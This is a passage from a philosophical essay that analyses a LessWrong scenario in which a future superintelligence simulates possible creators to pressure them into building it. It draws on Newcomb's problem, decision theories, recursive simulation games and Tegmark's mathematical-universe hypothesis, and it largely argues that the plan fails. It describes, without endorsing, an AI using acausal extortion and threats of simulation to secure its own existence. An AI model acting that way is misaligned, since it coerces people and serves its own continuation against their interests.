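This works as a defence of the trilemma, which is all that Bostrom claims to have established. It doesn't support any particular credence in being simulated. As Carlsmith points out, the second conditional starts from the assumption that we aren't simulated, so it can't support the view that we are. A simulated person also couldn't use the reply to work out how many simulations there are. Suppose you wake up in a white room with a sign saying that there are nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, and that the simulated people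 see signs with false numbers. You can't conclude that you are 90% likely to be simulated, because if you are, the nine is false. The figure of $10^{25}$ minds has the same weakness, because it is based on the physics of our universe. A simulator in a universe with other laws might be able to simulate far more minds or far fewer.

An imperfectly simulated mind may reason badly, which is a worse problem than having false evidence. A dreamer sees nothing odd in a kitchen that has become a railway station, and might accept a bad argument just as easily. A simulator that can delete memories might also be able to change which conclusions seem to follow from which premises. Bostrom's reply deals with misleading evidence, but it is itself an argument, so someone whose sense of logic had been altered would have no more reason to trust it than to trust the argument it defends.

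This makes it hard for anyone to become confident, by reasoning, that their own reasoning is unreliable, though it doesn't prove that nobody has a faulty mind. Suppose an accountant finds an empty pill bottle and calculates in her head, from the dose and her weight, that she has probably taken enough of a drug to ruin her mental arithmetic. The more firmly she believes the result, the less reason she has to trust the calculation. She can't use it to become sure that she took too much, but she can't conclude that she is fine either, so she is left with roughly the opinion she had before.

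The physicist Sean Carroll makes a related argument about Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers that form by chance from random fluctuations and have false memories. Some theories of the universe imply that such brains vastly outnumber ordinary people. Carroll calls belief in these theories cognitively unstable and rejects them for that reason. If you were a Boltzmann brain, you would have no reason to trust the physics that led you to think you were one.

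An edited mind can still reason well. If the simulator only deletes a student's memory of a flickering microbe, she can follow an argument as well as anyone, and Bostrom's reply applies to her. The simulator also has a reason to leave people's reasoning intact, because it needs approximate minds to make the same choices as possible creators would, for the same reasons. If it made them more easily persuaded by this argument, their agreement would not be evidence of how an unaltered person would respond. Minds with damaged reasoning might still exist because the simulator made mistakes or tried to save computation, but they would not help its plan.

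## How a simulated choice could bear on an unsimulated one

Possible creators who think they might be approximate minds have a reason to do what the simulator wants, as Elga's Dr. Evil has a reason to surrender. But they have this reason only if they believe that the simulator runs its simulations and treats the people in them according to their choices, and they can't observe whether it does. The simulator gains nothing by running the simulations unless doing so has some bearing on what possible creators do, and it can't send them anything.

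The plan therefore relies on two non-causal connections. First, approximate minds and possible creators have to choose alike, or the simulator learns nothing about the creators by watching the approximate minds. Second, what possible creators expect of the simulator has to depend on what it actually does. Philosophers have argued about connections of this kind since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle known as Newcomb's problem.

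### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already studied the player and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. It has been right about nearly every previous player.

In causal decision theory, the value of an act depends on what it causes. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. Taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000 either way, so under this theory the player should take both.

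Evidential decision theory judges an act by how well things would probably turn out, given that one does it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability $p$, whichever choice the player makes. The average winnings are then

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p) + 1{,}000$$

Taking one box is better when $2{,}000{,}000\,p > 1{,}001{,}000$, that is, when $p$ is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If it is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000.

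Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in several places. The right decision is the output that would have the best results everywhere the procedure runs. If the predictor simulated the player, the simulation ran the player's procedure, and a player whose procedure outputs "one box" gets the million, so this theory also implies that the player should take one box.

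In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% favoured one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld himself finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing.

He also mentions a case in which a causal theorist might take one box. If the predictor works by simulation, the player might be the simulated one, and their choice would then cause the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. Suppose the player puts the chance of this at $q$ and cares about the real player's winnings. Taking one box then gains a million dollars with probability $q$ and loses a thousand with probability $1-q$, so it is better whenever $q$ is above 1 in 1,001. The LessWrong plan has no such causal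 route, because an approximate mind's choice causes nothing in the possible creator's world.

### The questioner's analogy

The questioner on LessWrong feared the plan had the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The questioner supplied the first three matches in the table, and the others follow from them.

| Newcomb's problem | The simulator's plan |
|---|---|
| The player | The simulator |
| The predictor | A possible creator who thinks about the simulator |
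| The predictor's simulation of the player | The possible creator's thoughts about the simulator |
| Leaving the $1,000 behind | Paying for the simulations and treating approximate minds as planned |
| The million | A created being |

The simulator resembles the player in that it wants others to expect it to do something that takes a lot of resources, and once they have acted on that expectation, it could save those resources by not doing it. But the player knows that the predictor exists and has an excellent record, while the simulator has to guess whether anybody is thinking about it.

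In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, a very powerful mind predicts a human being. The plan differs mainly in that the possible creator, a human being, has to predict a very powerful mind. The questioner conceded that this made the human a worse predictor but wasn't sure that it ruled the plan out. Another participant thought it did, because no human has a good enough model of a superintelligence to tell one that would carry out the plan from one that would only appear to. The questioner replied that people can't predict a chess program's exact moves either, but they can tell that it will usually give up a pawn rather than its queen.

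People can indeed make broad predictions about powerful minds, but the plan needs predictions that differ according to what the simulator does. Let $a$ be the probability that a possible creator expects the simulations if the simulator runs them, and $b$ the probability if it doesn't. Suppose that possible creators who expect the simulations create a mind like the simulator, and that the others don't. If a created being is worth $V$ to the simulator and the simulations cost $c$, evidential theory recommends running them only when

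$$(a-b)\,V > c$$

With Newcomb's prizes, $a$ is $p$, $b$ is $1-p$ and $c/V$ is 0.001, which gives the same threshold of 50.05%. Suppose a human reasons that any powerful mind would want to exist, and concludes that there is a 60% chance of simulations. The human would reason this way whether or not the simulator ran any, so $a$ and $b$ are both 60%. The simulator would get the full benefit of the human's belief without running any simulations.

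The questioner suggested that $a$ and $b$ differ because the same decision algorithm runs in both the simulator and a human thinking about the simulator. That could be true if the decision were as simple as a multiplication. But the simulator's decision presumably depends on the resources it would need, its alternatives and much else that the human doesn't know. A person who thinks "it would want to exist, so it would do this" leaves out nearly everything that could make the simulator decide against running the simulations.

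The rules of the puzzle also require the predictor to pay, while a possible creator could predict the simulator perfectly and still refuse to create anything.

The approximate minds have no role in the analogy except as something the simulator uses resources to run. Making them more accurate would not help a human predict the simulator. One could give them a role by reversing the analogy, so that the simulator is the predictor, the possible creator is the player and the approximate minds are the predictor's simulations. The powerful mind would then be predicting the human, as in the original puzzle. But this simulator can't put anything in the possible creator's boxes, because it can reward or punish only the approximate minds.

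### Choosing alike for the same reasons

The connection between an approximate mind and a possible creator is more promising, because both face the same question. This connection requires the same-choice standard, under which the two tend to make the same choice for the same reasons.

Oesterheld explains this kind of likeness with a game based on one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and can't communicate. Each can cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or defect, which gives the defector $5. Defecting earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but each player gets only $5 if all defect and $38 if all cooperate. Oesterheld thinks you should cooperate if the other 19 players are exact copies of you, because they would all do whatever you did.

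He thinks the same is true of near-copies whose differences don't affect their reasoning. One might have forgotten a childhood memory, another might be better at basketball, and a third might have received the letter in a different font. By the same logic, an approximate mind who remembers a yellow kitchen could still make the same choice as a possible creator who remembers a blue one. A small difference in their attitudes to threats would matter far more.

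The likeness needn't be perfect. Suppose the probability that each of the others cooperates is higher by $d$ if you cooperate. Your expected gain from their cooperation is then $19 \times 2 \times d$, or $38d$ dollars, and you give up $5. Under evidential theory, cooperating is therefore the better choice if $d$ is above about 13 percentage points.

When Hofstadter tried a version of the game on 20 of his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and six cooperated. One of the six said that he didn't want an international journal to report that he had defected. A simulated copy of him would presumably have cooperated too if the simulation included the journal, but without the journal the copy might have defected, even though its mind was the same as his.

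The standard mentions reasons because people can choose alike without their reasoning having anything to do with it. In an invented example of Yudkowsky's, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. Then a second study finds a gene that causes both the abscesses and a habit of chewing gum:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
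| Chew gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum protects people in both groups. But someone who looks only at the overall correlation might give it up, because chewing is a sign of having the gene. Functional theory recommends chewing, since the gene doesn't run anyone's decision procedure. Oesterheld argues that evidential theory may recommend it too, because if the gene works by giving people a craving, someone who decides by reading studies learns nothing about their genes from the decision.

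An approximate mind and a possible creator might both give in to the simulator because both are timid. Their choices might stop matching as soon as one of them thought the matter through.

Oesterheld also points out that acting for a particular reason gives you no evidence about people who don't know or care about that reason. If an approximate mind complies because of the LessWrong argument, that is evidence only about possible creators who know the argument and take it seriously. Other people might create a powerful mind out of curiosity or for money, but they would do so whether or not anyone ran simulations. The simulator can gain only from people whose decision the argument would change, and there may be very few of them.

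If a simulation drifts from the original person's life, it is harder for the simulated choice to bear on the original's, because the two people may face different choices or weigh them differently. A simulator with a record of the original could correct the approximate mind whenever it strayed. But their choices would then match because of the corrections, and the approximate mind's reasoning would have no more bearing on the original than before. A very large number of near-copies might make up for some of the lost connection, but nobody knows how much.

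People who care about the world outside any simulation may not know whether they are simulated themselves. Their choices have their ordinary effects on that world if they are unsimulated, but little bearing on it if they are poor simulations of somebody else. So the less accurate they think simulations are, the more reason they have to choose as though they were unsimulated.

### Weak correlations and large stakes

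Under evidential theory, a very weak connection can matter if enough depends on it. Oesterheld considers a universe so large that it contains a billion agents whose decisions are slightly correlated with yours, even if 99.99% of all agents' decisions aren't. If your cooperating raises the probability that each of the billion cooperates by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more cooperators. He distinguishes this from Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous payoff is very unlikely. Here, if the agents' decisions are mostly independent of one another, there will very likely be many extra cooperators.

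In Oesterheld's case, everybody has to decide whether to help people with other values, so your answer is some evidence of theirs. The simulator has to decide whether to spend resources on simulations, while the possible creators have to decide whether to create something, so a yes from the simulator isn't obviously evidence of a yes from them. This makes it unclear whether the simulator can rely on numbers in the same way. If it could, a small increase in probability would be enough. For example, if running its simulations raised the probability that each of a billion possible creators would create a mind like it by one in a million, it could expect a thousand extra created beings.

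The choice to run the simulations might even be evidence that possible creators will decide not to create the simulator. A person who concludes that a certain kind of mind would make threats has a good reason not to build one. If possible creators tended to react this way, and could predict the simulator slightly better than chance, running the simulations might lower each creator's probability of creating it by one in a million. The simulator should then expect a thousand fewer created beings. Oesterheld doubts that negative correlations are common among agents who reason in similar ways about the same problem, but that doesn't cover agents who face different problems. Nobody knows whether the correlation here is positive or negative, and large numbers would magnify its effect either way.

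More knowledge can also weaken the connection. In Oesterheld's story of a devious postal worker, a player who is about to post a vote to cooperate learns from a reliable source that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Cooperating no longer tells the player much about what the others will do, so the evidential reason for it disappears. The simulator could find itself in the same position. If its approximate minds were good enough to show it how possible creators would choose, its own later decision about how to treat them would tell it little more. (It might still keep to a policy it had chosen before it knew, but that is a question about commitment.)

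Under functional decision theory, correlations alone don't link two choices, however many there are. The choices must come from the same procedure or share part of one. Exact copies clearly meet this condition, but the theory has no agreed formal rule for near-copies. Two people who work through the same argument step by step would probably meet it. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence and a human who has spent an afternoon thinking about the argument would.

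### Programs that simulate each other

Formal results exist for agents that have much better access to each other. Many of them concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each player submits a computer program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, neither has any reason to switch, because the other's program would defect against a different one. But the players have to agree on exactly the same code, since a program with one extra comment would not count as a copy even if it behaved identically.

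Another kind of program simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. This approach depends less on the exact code, but each program must still be able to run the other.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two AI agents that watch a simulation of their own game before they play it. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate. The simulated agents have no simulation to watch, so agents that have watched one know they are real and can safely defect.

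Kovarik and colleagues then let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and the agents in that one may watch another, and so on. The nesting eventually ends because each attempt to start a simulation has a small chance, say 1%, of failing. Two agents that have just watched 40 nested simulations can't tell whether they are real or whether another pair is watching them. Only the real agents' choices determine the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

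Suppose mutual cooperation pays each agent 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and defecting against a cooperator pays 5. Both agents follow the rule of cooperating unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. At every level, there is a 1% chance that the agents are the real ones. An agent that breaks the rule and defects gets 5 if it is real. If it isn't, everyone who is watching defects too, and its real counterpart gets 1. The average payoff is

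$$0.01 \times 5 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.04$$

Cooperating pays 3, so neither agent has a reason to defect.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that the game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round, so known results about repeated games apply to it. The equivalence also holds from the point of view of an agent inside the game that doesn't know whether it is real. Some stable outcomes are unfair, since one agent could use the same kind of rule to make the other tolerate defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

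This shows that uncertainty about being simulated can change what rational agents do, and that one agent can use that uncertainty to extort another. But the proof assumes that a device can simulate both agents faithfully, for example because it has their source code, and that the real agents see the results. The LessWrong simulator has no such access to possible creators, and they do not see what the approximate minds do. Kovarik and colleagues also distinguish their case from the question of whether human beings are simulated. Their agents know how the world works and are unsure only of their place in it, while people who learned they were simulated would have to change their view of the world itself.

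### Simulating yourself

A woman expects to lose her job tomorrow unless a quantum event with a one-in-a-thousand chance prevents it. She decides to run a million simulations of people in her present situation and to make the event occur in every one. If she follows through, nearly everyone who has her experiences today will still have a job tomorrow. Merely deciding to run the simulations seems to give her grounds for optimism. A commenter on *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, a 2015 LessWrong post, suggested a plan like this.

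In this version of the argument, the simulator wants to affect its own situation. Paul Almond, who had earlier proposed resurrecting people with a random generator, wrote a 2010 essay on whether you can retroactively put yourself in a simulation. In a companion essay that Oesterheld quotes, Almond applies evidential decision theory to whole civilizations. A civilization's decision to run simulations is evidence that others like it do the same, including any that might be simulating it. If it treats its simulated people kindly, it also gains evidence that its own simulators are kind. Almond imagines a civilization trying to secure an afterlife for itself in this way.

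Oesterheld adds that the decision may hardly change the probability of being simulated. Suppose the decision doubles a civilization's estimate of how many simulated histories there are for each real one. If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the share of people who are simulated rises from 9% to 17%. But if the estimate rises from 10,000 to 20,000, the share rises only from 99.99% to 99.995%. This objection doesn't affect the part about kindness, because a civilization that is almost certainly simulated would still want its simulators to be kind.

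*Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* proposes a secular movement to build simulations in which people have a long and happy life after death. The title refers to the Calvinist doctrine of irresistible grace, and the post compares people who take one box in Newcomb's problem to believers who act in keeping with a fate already settled. Like approximate minds, the simulated people only have to be unable to tell whether they are simulated. They needn't resemble anyone in particular.

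The post argues that even people who would take both boxes should become more confident that they have such an afterlife. If some people badly want to build these simulations, somebody may already have built one that contains us. Because this is ordinary evidence about what people tend to do, not acausal influence, it doesn't give a causal theorist a selfish reason to join the movement. In the comments, the author accepts that joining might raise a person's credence in an afterlife but leaves open whether joining makes an afterlife more likely.

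Another commenter objected that if such simulations were common, we should expect to be in the afterlife already. Suppose each simulated person lives for 80 years and then spends 10,000 years in heaven. Less than 1% of the person's time comes before death, so finding yourself in that part is some evidence that such simulations aren't common. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2021) warns against assuming that finding lots of simulations would raise the odds of being in one. For instance, if simulators usually stopped their simulations before the inhabitants could build their own, people who had built some would have less reason to think they were simulated.

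Turchin's plan for rescuing people from past suffering uses similar odds to help someone else. Suppose the superintelligence creates 1,000 versions of a sufferer's next moment, each with less pain. If the person is equally likely to continue as any of these or as the original, the chance of relief is 1,000 in 1,001. The plan doesn't need the same-choice standard, because the sufferer makes no choice. Turchin notes that updateless decision theory, which judges a policy by its overall consequences, might not support the plan. The original person would still be in pain, and the superintelligence would have added 1,000 people who felt better.

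The woman with the job has the same difficulty. If she is unsimulated, she will almost certainly be out of work tomorrow, and she will still have to pay for a million simulations.

### The causal theorist's objection

A causal theorist would say that the woman is either simulated or not, and that her resolution can't change that. Likewise, however many possible creators in other universes create a mind like the simulator, the simulator can't cause there to be one more, so it does better to keep its resources. The same reasoning recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

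The usual reply is that people who take one box end up much richer, and that a theory of rational choice shouldn't predictably leave its followers poor. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has rewarded people for being irrational, and that the player who took both boxes never had a chance at the million because the box that could have held it was already empty.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed gives an example without a predictor. In it, the past determines everything you do, and you must take one of two bets on the claim that the past causes you to take Bet 2.

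| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays better whatever the past was like, so causal theory seems to recommend it. But if you take Bet 1, the claim is false and you lose a dollar, while if you take Bet 2, the claim is true and you win a dollar. Some causal theorists doubt that this is a genuine decision problem, since only one of the two choices was ever possible. Still, it is hard to see why anyone should choose a certain loss over a certain gain.

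Causal theorists can get some of the benefits of the other theories by committing themselves in advance. Oesterheld imagines someone who learns that she will play the donation game tomorrow against copies of herself that don't exist yet. If she commits tonight to cooperating, she causes all the copies to cooperate. But this works only because the copies will be made from her future self. Possible creators in other universes aren't copies of the simulator, so no commitment it makes can cause them to do anything.

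Rejecting causal decision theory wouldn't be enough to make the plan work, because the other theories still require a connection between the simulator's conduct and what a human expects of it. A causal decision theorist who was convinced that the simulations existed might still comply, for the same reason as Dr. Evil. But that person would also have to believe that the simulator followed some other theory, since a simulator that reasoned causally would have no reason to run simulations for this purpose.

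## What the argument assumes about mathematical universes

Suppose engineers switch the simulator on in 2090, and in 2100 it begins to plan "its own creation". It can't cause the engineers to switch it on, because they did so ten years earlier. A decision theory that recognises non-causal connections doesn't change this, because although the simulator's choice might be evidence of what the engineers decided, the simulator already knows what they decided. "Its own creation" therefore needs a more careful reading, and there are at least three possible ones.

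The simulator's "own creation" could mean its origin in its own universe. In 2089, the engineers might have tried to guess what the simulator would do and acted on that guess. This reading requires no other universes, and the simulator may have detailed records of the people involved. But by 2100 the engineers have already made their decision, so the simulator can gain nothing more from them.

The mind's "creation" could refer instead to the origin of similar minds elsewhere in a physical multiverse, for instance on planets too far away for their light to have reached us. Some of those planets may have engineers whose decisions the simulator doesn't know. This reading assumes that such places exist and that the simulator counts a similar mind there as more of its own existence, but it assumes nothing unusual about mathematics.

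A mind's "own creation" could also mean that it comes to occupy a larger share of all mathematical structures. This assumes that every such structure is as real as our universe, that there is a fact about how much each one counts, and that the simulator's choices have some bearing on that share.

The questioner on LessWrong explained that by the probability of the mind's creation they meant the proportion of the mathematical universe in which it exists. A mind that certainly exists in one world may be missing from others, so it could still want to raise that proportion after somebody had built it. But the questioner didn't always keep to this meaning. When a participant objected that the simulator could know almost nothing about the people it was guessing at, the questioner answered that they lived in the same universe as the future mind, and even on the same planet. That answer helps only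 if the simulator is concerned with its origin here. The engineers in Oslo left records, but they have already decided whether to build the mind. People in another mathematical structure might count as undecided, but the simulator has no records of them.

### Tegmark's hypothesis

Tegmark (2007), in *The Mathematical Universe*, starts by assuming a reality completely independent of human beings. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle" or "tree". Tegmark calls such words baggage. Removing this baggage leaves only abstract items and the relations between them, which he calls a mathematical structure.

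One of Tegmark's examples has two items, 0 and 1, with the rules 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Another has the items "even" and "odd", where two evens or two odds make even, and an even and an odd make odd. Replacing 0 with "even" and 1 with "odd" turns the first set of rules into the second, so Tegmark concludes that they are one structure with two sets of labels. He uses the same reasoning to argue that if our universe matches some mathematical structure relation for relation, it is that structure.

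This leaves the physicist John Wheeler's question of why our universe has these equations and not others. Tegmark answers that nothing singles ours out, because all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. He calls this collection the Level IV multiverse. (Levels I to III are physical, and consist of distant regions of space, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics.) He doesn't think everything imaginable exists, since many imagined things have no consistent mathematical definition. So imagining a simulator with certain powers and aims doesn't show that any mathematical structure contains it.

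Nobody creates or destroys a mathematical structure, and it has no location in time. Tegmark compares a universe's history to a videotape and the present moment to a single frame. The engineers' decision in 2090 and the simulator's plans in 2100 are likewise parts of one unchanging object.

*Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that an independent reality must have a description free of subjective ingredients, but objects that this shows only that the world *instantiates* a mathematical structure, as three eggs in a bowl instantiate the number three without being that number. Tegmark replies that any property of the world beyond its structure would have no observable effects. This makes his view hard to refute, but it also means that no observation favours it over the more modest one. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) asks whether he has replaced the "god-of-the-gaps" with a "mathematics-of-the-gaps",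 using mathematics to fill in where explanations run out.

### Whether anyone has to run the simulation

Tegmark also asks whether a simulated universe exists "more" if somebody runs it on a computer. A computer's memory amounts to one very long whole number, and a program is a rule that turns each number into the next. The whole run is therefore a mathematical structure, which already exists under his hypothesis.

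The computer may not have to calculate anything. Time inside a simulation need not correspond to time in the computer, so the computer could store the entire history at once, like a film on a disc. It could instead store only the laws and the starting conditions, which might take up very little space. Tegmark thinks a complete description of our universe and its quantum branches would probably fit on a memory stick. He finds it absurd that the stick's existence should affect whether the people it describes are real.

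*The mathematical universe*, a LessWrong post from 2010, reaches the same hypothesis by first supposing that our universe is a computer simulation. Its author discovered only later that Tegmark had already published the idea.

If Tegmark is right, the simulator's plan has a serious problem. The plan relies on a possible creator thinking, "I might be one of the minds that the simulator is running." But if people in simulations that nobody runs are just as real, running the simulations doesn't add any people. A comment on *The simulation argument, as I understand it*, another LessWrong post, raises the possibility that we are most likely not even a simulation but "just a mathematical construct".

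The created being raises the same problem. In the thread about acausal extortion, one participant pointed out that you can't defeat an abstract mind by preventing anyone from building it. By the same reasoning, you can't bring an abstract mind into existence by building it, because it exists in every structure that contains it and no structures are ever added.

This doesn't make ordinary choices pointless. If a woman waters her tomato plant, the structure she lives in contains a healthy plant because of what she did. As the same participant said, people can't change the future but they do determine it. The difficulty arises only for someone who wants to improve the whole collection of structures. Whatever the woman does, that collection contains both her structure and one where someone just like her forgets the plant. A simulator that wants to exist in more of mathematical reality therefore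 needs a measure, meaning a weighting of how much each structure or observer counts, and its choices have to affect the result.

### Weighting by length of description

The best-known candidate is the universal distribution, which gives more weight to things with short descriptions. Tegmark discusses a version of it for structures whose relations a computer can work out in a finite number of steps. Each of these has a description made of finitely many bits, and a description of $k$ bits gets the weight

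$$2^{-k}$$

A description's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. A 10-bit description has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. There are infinitely many descriptions, but their weights can still have a finite total. If the descriptions are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1.

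Tegmark thinks that limiting reality to computable structures might help explain why our physical laws are fairly simple, and the weighting also favours simple structures. The blogger Scott Alexander used a similar idea in 2025 when he defended Tegmark's hypothesis as an answer to arguments for the existence of God. He argued that a collection of all mathematical objects needs a prior that favours the simpler ones, which would explain why we live in a universe simple enough to understand. This is partly right, because infinitely many structures can't all have the same positive weight, and most must have very little. But the weights don't have to follow simplicity. The billionth structure on a list could have the largest weight, with smaller weights for all the others, and the total could still be finite.

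Although the simulator can't change the weight of its own universe, which depends only on the length of the universe's description, it may be able to change the weight of a particular kind of observer. It would do this by exploiting the two parts of an observer's description, which are the laws of the universe and an address that locates the observer within it.

Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits to describe, and the universe has $2^{100}$ places where a mind could be. Picking out one place takes 100 bits, so a mind that occurs in a single place has a description of 1,100 bits and a weight of $2^{-1100}$. Now suppose the simulator runs $2^{40}$ copies of that mind, or about 1.1 trillion. Each copy has its own 100-bit address, and any of these addresses leads to the same mind. The total weight is

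$$2^{40} \times 2^{-1100} = 2^{-1060}$$

which is what a single mind would have if its description were 40 bits shorter. If the copies are evenly spaced, the saving is easy to see. One of them must be among the first $2^{60}$ places, so an address of 60 bits is enough to find it.

The simulator could achieve the same thing with a single copy by putting it somewhere easy to specify. If the mind were at the exact centre of the largest object in the universe, for example, a short program might find it without a long description of its location.

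### What the copies would gain

The extra weight could make a possible creator more confident of being simulated, but a trillion copies may not be enough. Suppose she lives in the universe with 1,000-bit laws. The simulator lives in a slightly more complicated universe, with 1,050-bit laws, and runs $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) approximate minds whose experiences exactly match the possible creator's.

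| | Bits for the laws | Bits for one address | Number of minds | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible creator | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | $2^{-1100}$ |
| Approximate minds | 1,050 | 100 | $2^{40}$ | $2^{-1110}$ |

The odds that she is simulated are only 1 in 1,024, although there are a trillion approximate minds and only one of her. In a finite world where everyone counts equally, she would be almost certain that she was simulated. If the lengths of the two laws were swapped, the odds in favour of simulation would be $2^{90}$ to 1. Nobody knows how long either description is, so the calculation could favour either conclusion.

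The simulator wants more minds like itself, and the approximate minds are not like it. If copies count, it could copy itself instead. Suppose one copy of the simulator needs as much computation as a million approximate minds. With the resources for a trillion approximate minds, it could run a million copies of itself and raise its own weight about a millionfold, without influencing anybody. To prefer simulating approximate minds, it would have to expect created beings elsewhere to be worth more than the million copies it could run itself.

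The simulator might not care about copies in its own world. The questioner also spoke of a mind that wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and a second copy in the same world doesn't add a world. But then the trillion approximate minds don't directly increase its share either. They can help only through the supposed link between the simulator's choices and those of possible creators in other worlds.

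### Infinity, language and evidence

The example above had a finite number of places, but Tegmark points out that eternal inflation, a theory of the early universe, predicts infinitely many planets, civilizations and computers. If infinitely many copies of a mind already exist, adding another trillion doesn't make the number larger.

Comparing proportions doesn't always help, because the answer can depend on the order in which you count. If there are infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, you can list them with two simulated people after each unsimulated one, so that two thirds of the list is simulated, or list the same people alternately, so that only half of it is. The universal distribution avoids this problem because distant places have longer addresses and therefore less weight. But then a person's weight depends on how far they are from the point where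 the addresses begin, and there is no obvious place in the universe to put that point.

Equal weights are also impossible for a broad class of computable universes, as the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert points out. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), he adds that one can't derive a measure based on coin tosses from facts about which universes can simulate which, at least when they can all simulate one another. This doesn't rule out a measure based on description length.

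The length of a description depends on the language it is in. You can translate a description from one general-purpose computer language into another by adding a fixed translation program. If that program is 200 bits long, the choice of language could change a weight by a factor of up to $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, whereas the trillion copies changed it by a factor of about $10^{12}$. Somebody could design a language in which a single bit stands for the simulator's universe, which would give that universe half of all the weight. Tegmark calls this dependence on language a major concern and says there is no obvious candidate for which language to use.

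The choice of language matters less for comparisons within one universe, because both sides share the same description of the laws, but the plan needs comparisons between universes. A simulator would have to know which possible creators have a lot of weight, and a possible creator would have to guess which language the simulator was using. If the measure is a matter of what the simulator cares about, different simulators could use different measures without any of them being mistaken.

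It is also unclear whether our universe has a finite description. Tegmark concedes that virtually every successful theory in physics breaks his rule about computable structures, because these theories use continuous quantities, which can take infinitely many digits to write down. He hopes physicists will eventually find something discrete underlying those quantities.

*Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009) identifies two predictions that Tegmark considers testable. One is that physicists will discover many more mathematical regularities in nature. They probably will, but a physicist who thinks mathematics only describes the world would expect the same. The other is that the parallel universes exist, but by Tegmark's definition nothing in them is related to anything in ours. An indirect test might be possible. If a measure implied that nearly all observers see much messier laws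 than we do, our observations would count against it. But a defender of the hypothesis could then choose another language, which would give a different measure.

### Universes that simulate themselves

Wolpert proves that it is mathematically possible, under certain conditions, for a universe to contain a simulation of itself. This might seem to let a simulator bring about its own creation after all. He considers universes with discrete time and deterministic laws, which consist of a computer and its surroundings. The surroundings have a finite number of states, and the computer can add memory without limit.

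His first result is that one universe can simulate another if the first can run any computer program and a computer can calculate how the second develops. When both universes meet both conditions, each can simulate the other. For a universe to simulate itself, someone in it must also be able to load the program before feeding in data about the surroundings. Then, for any chosen time, some program eventually outputs the state of the entire universe at that time, including the computer's own state.

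One of Wolpert's examples shows how a computer can simulate a universe that includes itself without creating an endless series of computers inside computers. A laptop receives a complete description of its surroundings at midnight and then only counts seconds until one o'clock. At one o'clock its memory contains the midnight description and the number 3,600. Only then does it start to calculate what its surroundings were like at one o'clock, and it finishes at, say, five. Its memory now holds a complete description of the universe at one o'clock, including the laptop. The simulated laptop never had to simulate anything, because it was still counting. Wolpert admits that this might look like a mild form of cheating, and describes another version in which the computer calculates continually.

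The laptop can't finish by one o'clock. If it did, its memory at that moment would have to contain a full description of itself and its surroundings, which would be longer than the memory itself. Wolpert proves that a self-simulation always finishes later than the moment it simulates.

He claims only that self-simulation is logically possible and doesn't assume that our universe meets the conditions for it. He also shows that no general method can determine, for every universe, whether it can simulate itself.

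Wolpert says that if we ran such a simulation, it would be meaningless to ask which of the two identical versions was really us, and we would be both parent and child. "Parent" here means the one who runs the program. In the laptop example, the simulated history starts at midnight, when the laptop is already on the desk with its program loaded, so it doesn't include the factory that made the laptop. None of the self-simulations in his proof include the making of the computer, because each begins with a working one.

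The simulator in Oslo could also run an ordinary simulation of the years before 2090, if it knew enough about them. If the simulation were accurate, simulated engineers would switch on a simulated simulator. But the simulation would have no effect on what the real engineers did, and if they had refused, there would be no computer to run it.

Two universes that simulate each other also have this problem. On the ordinary view, each simulation needs a working computer, and the loop doesn't explain where either computer came from. On Tegmark's view, both universes exist whether or not anyone simulates them. He imagines a memory stick that describes a multiverse containing an identical memory stick, so that the stick might seem to support its own existence. He sees no puzzle about which came first, because creation happens only within a spacetime and the multiverse as a whole has no before or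 after.

### Müller's algorithmic idealism

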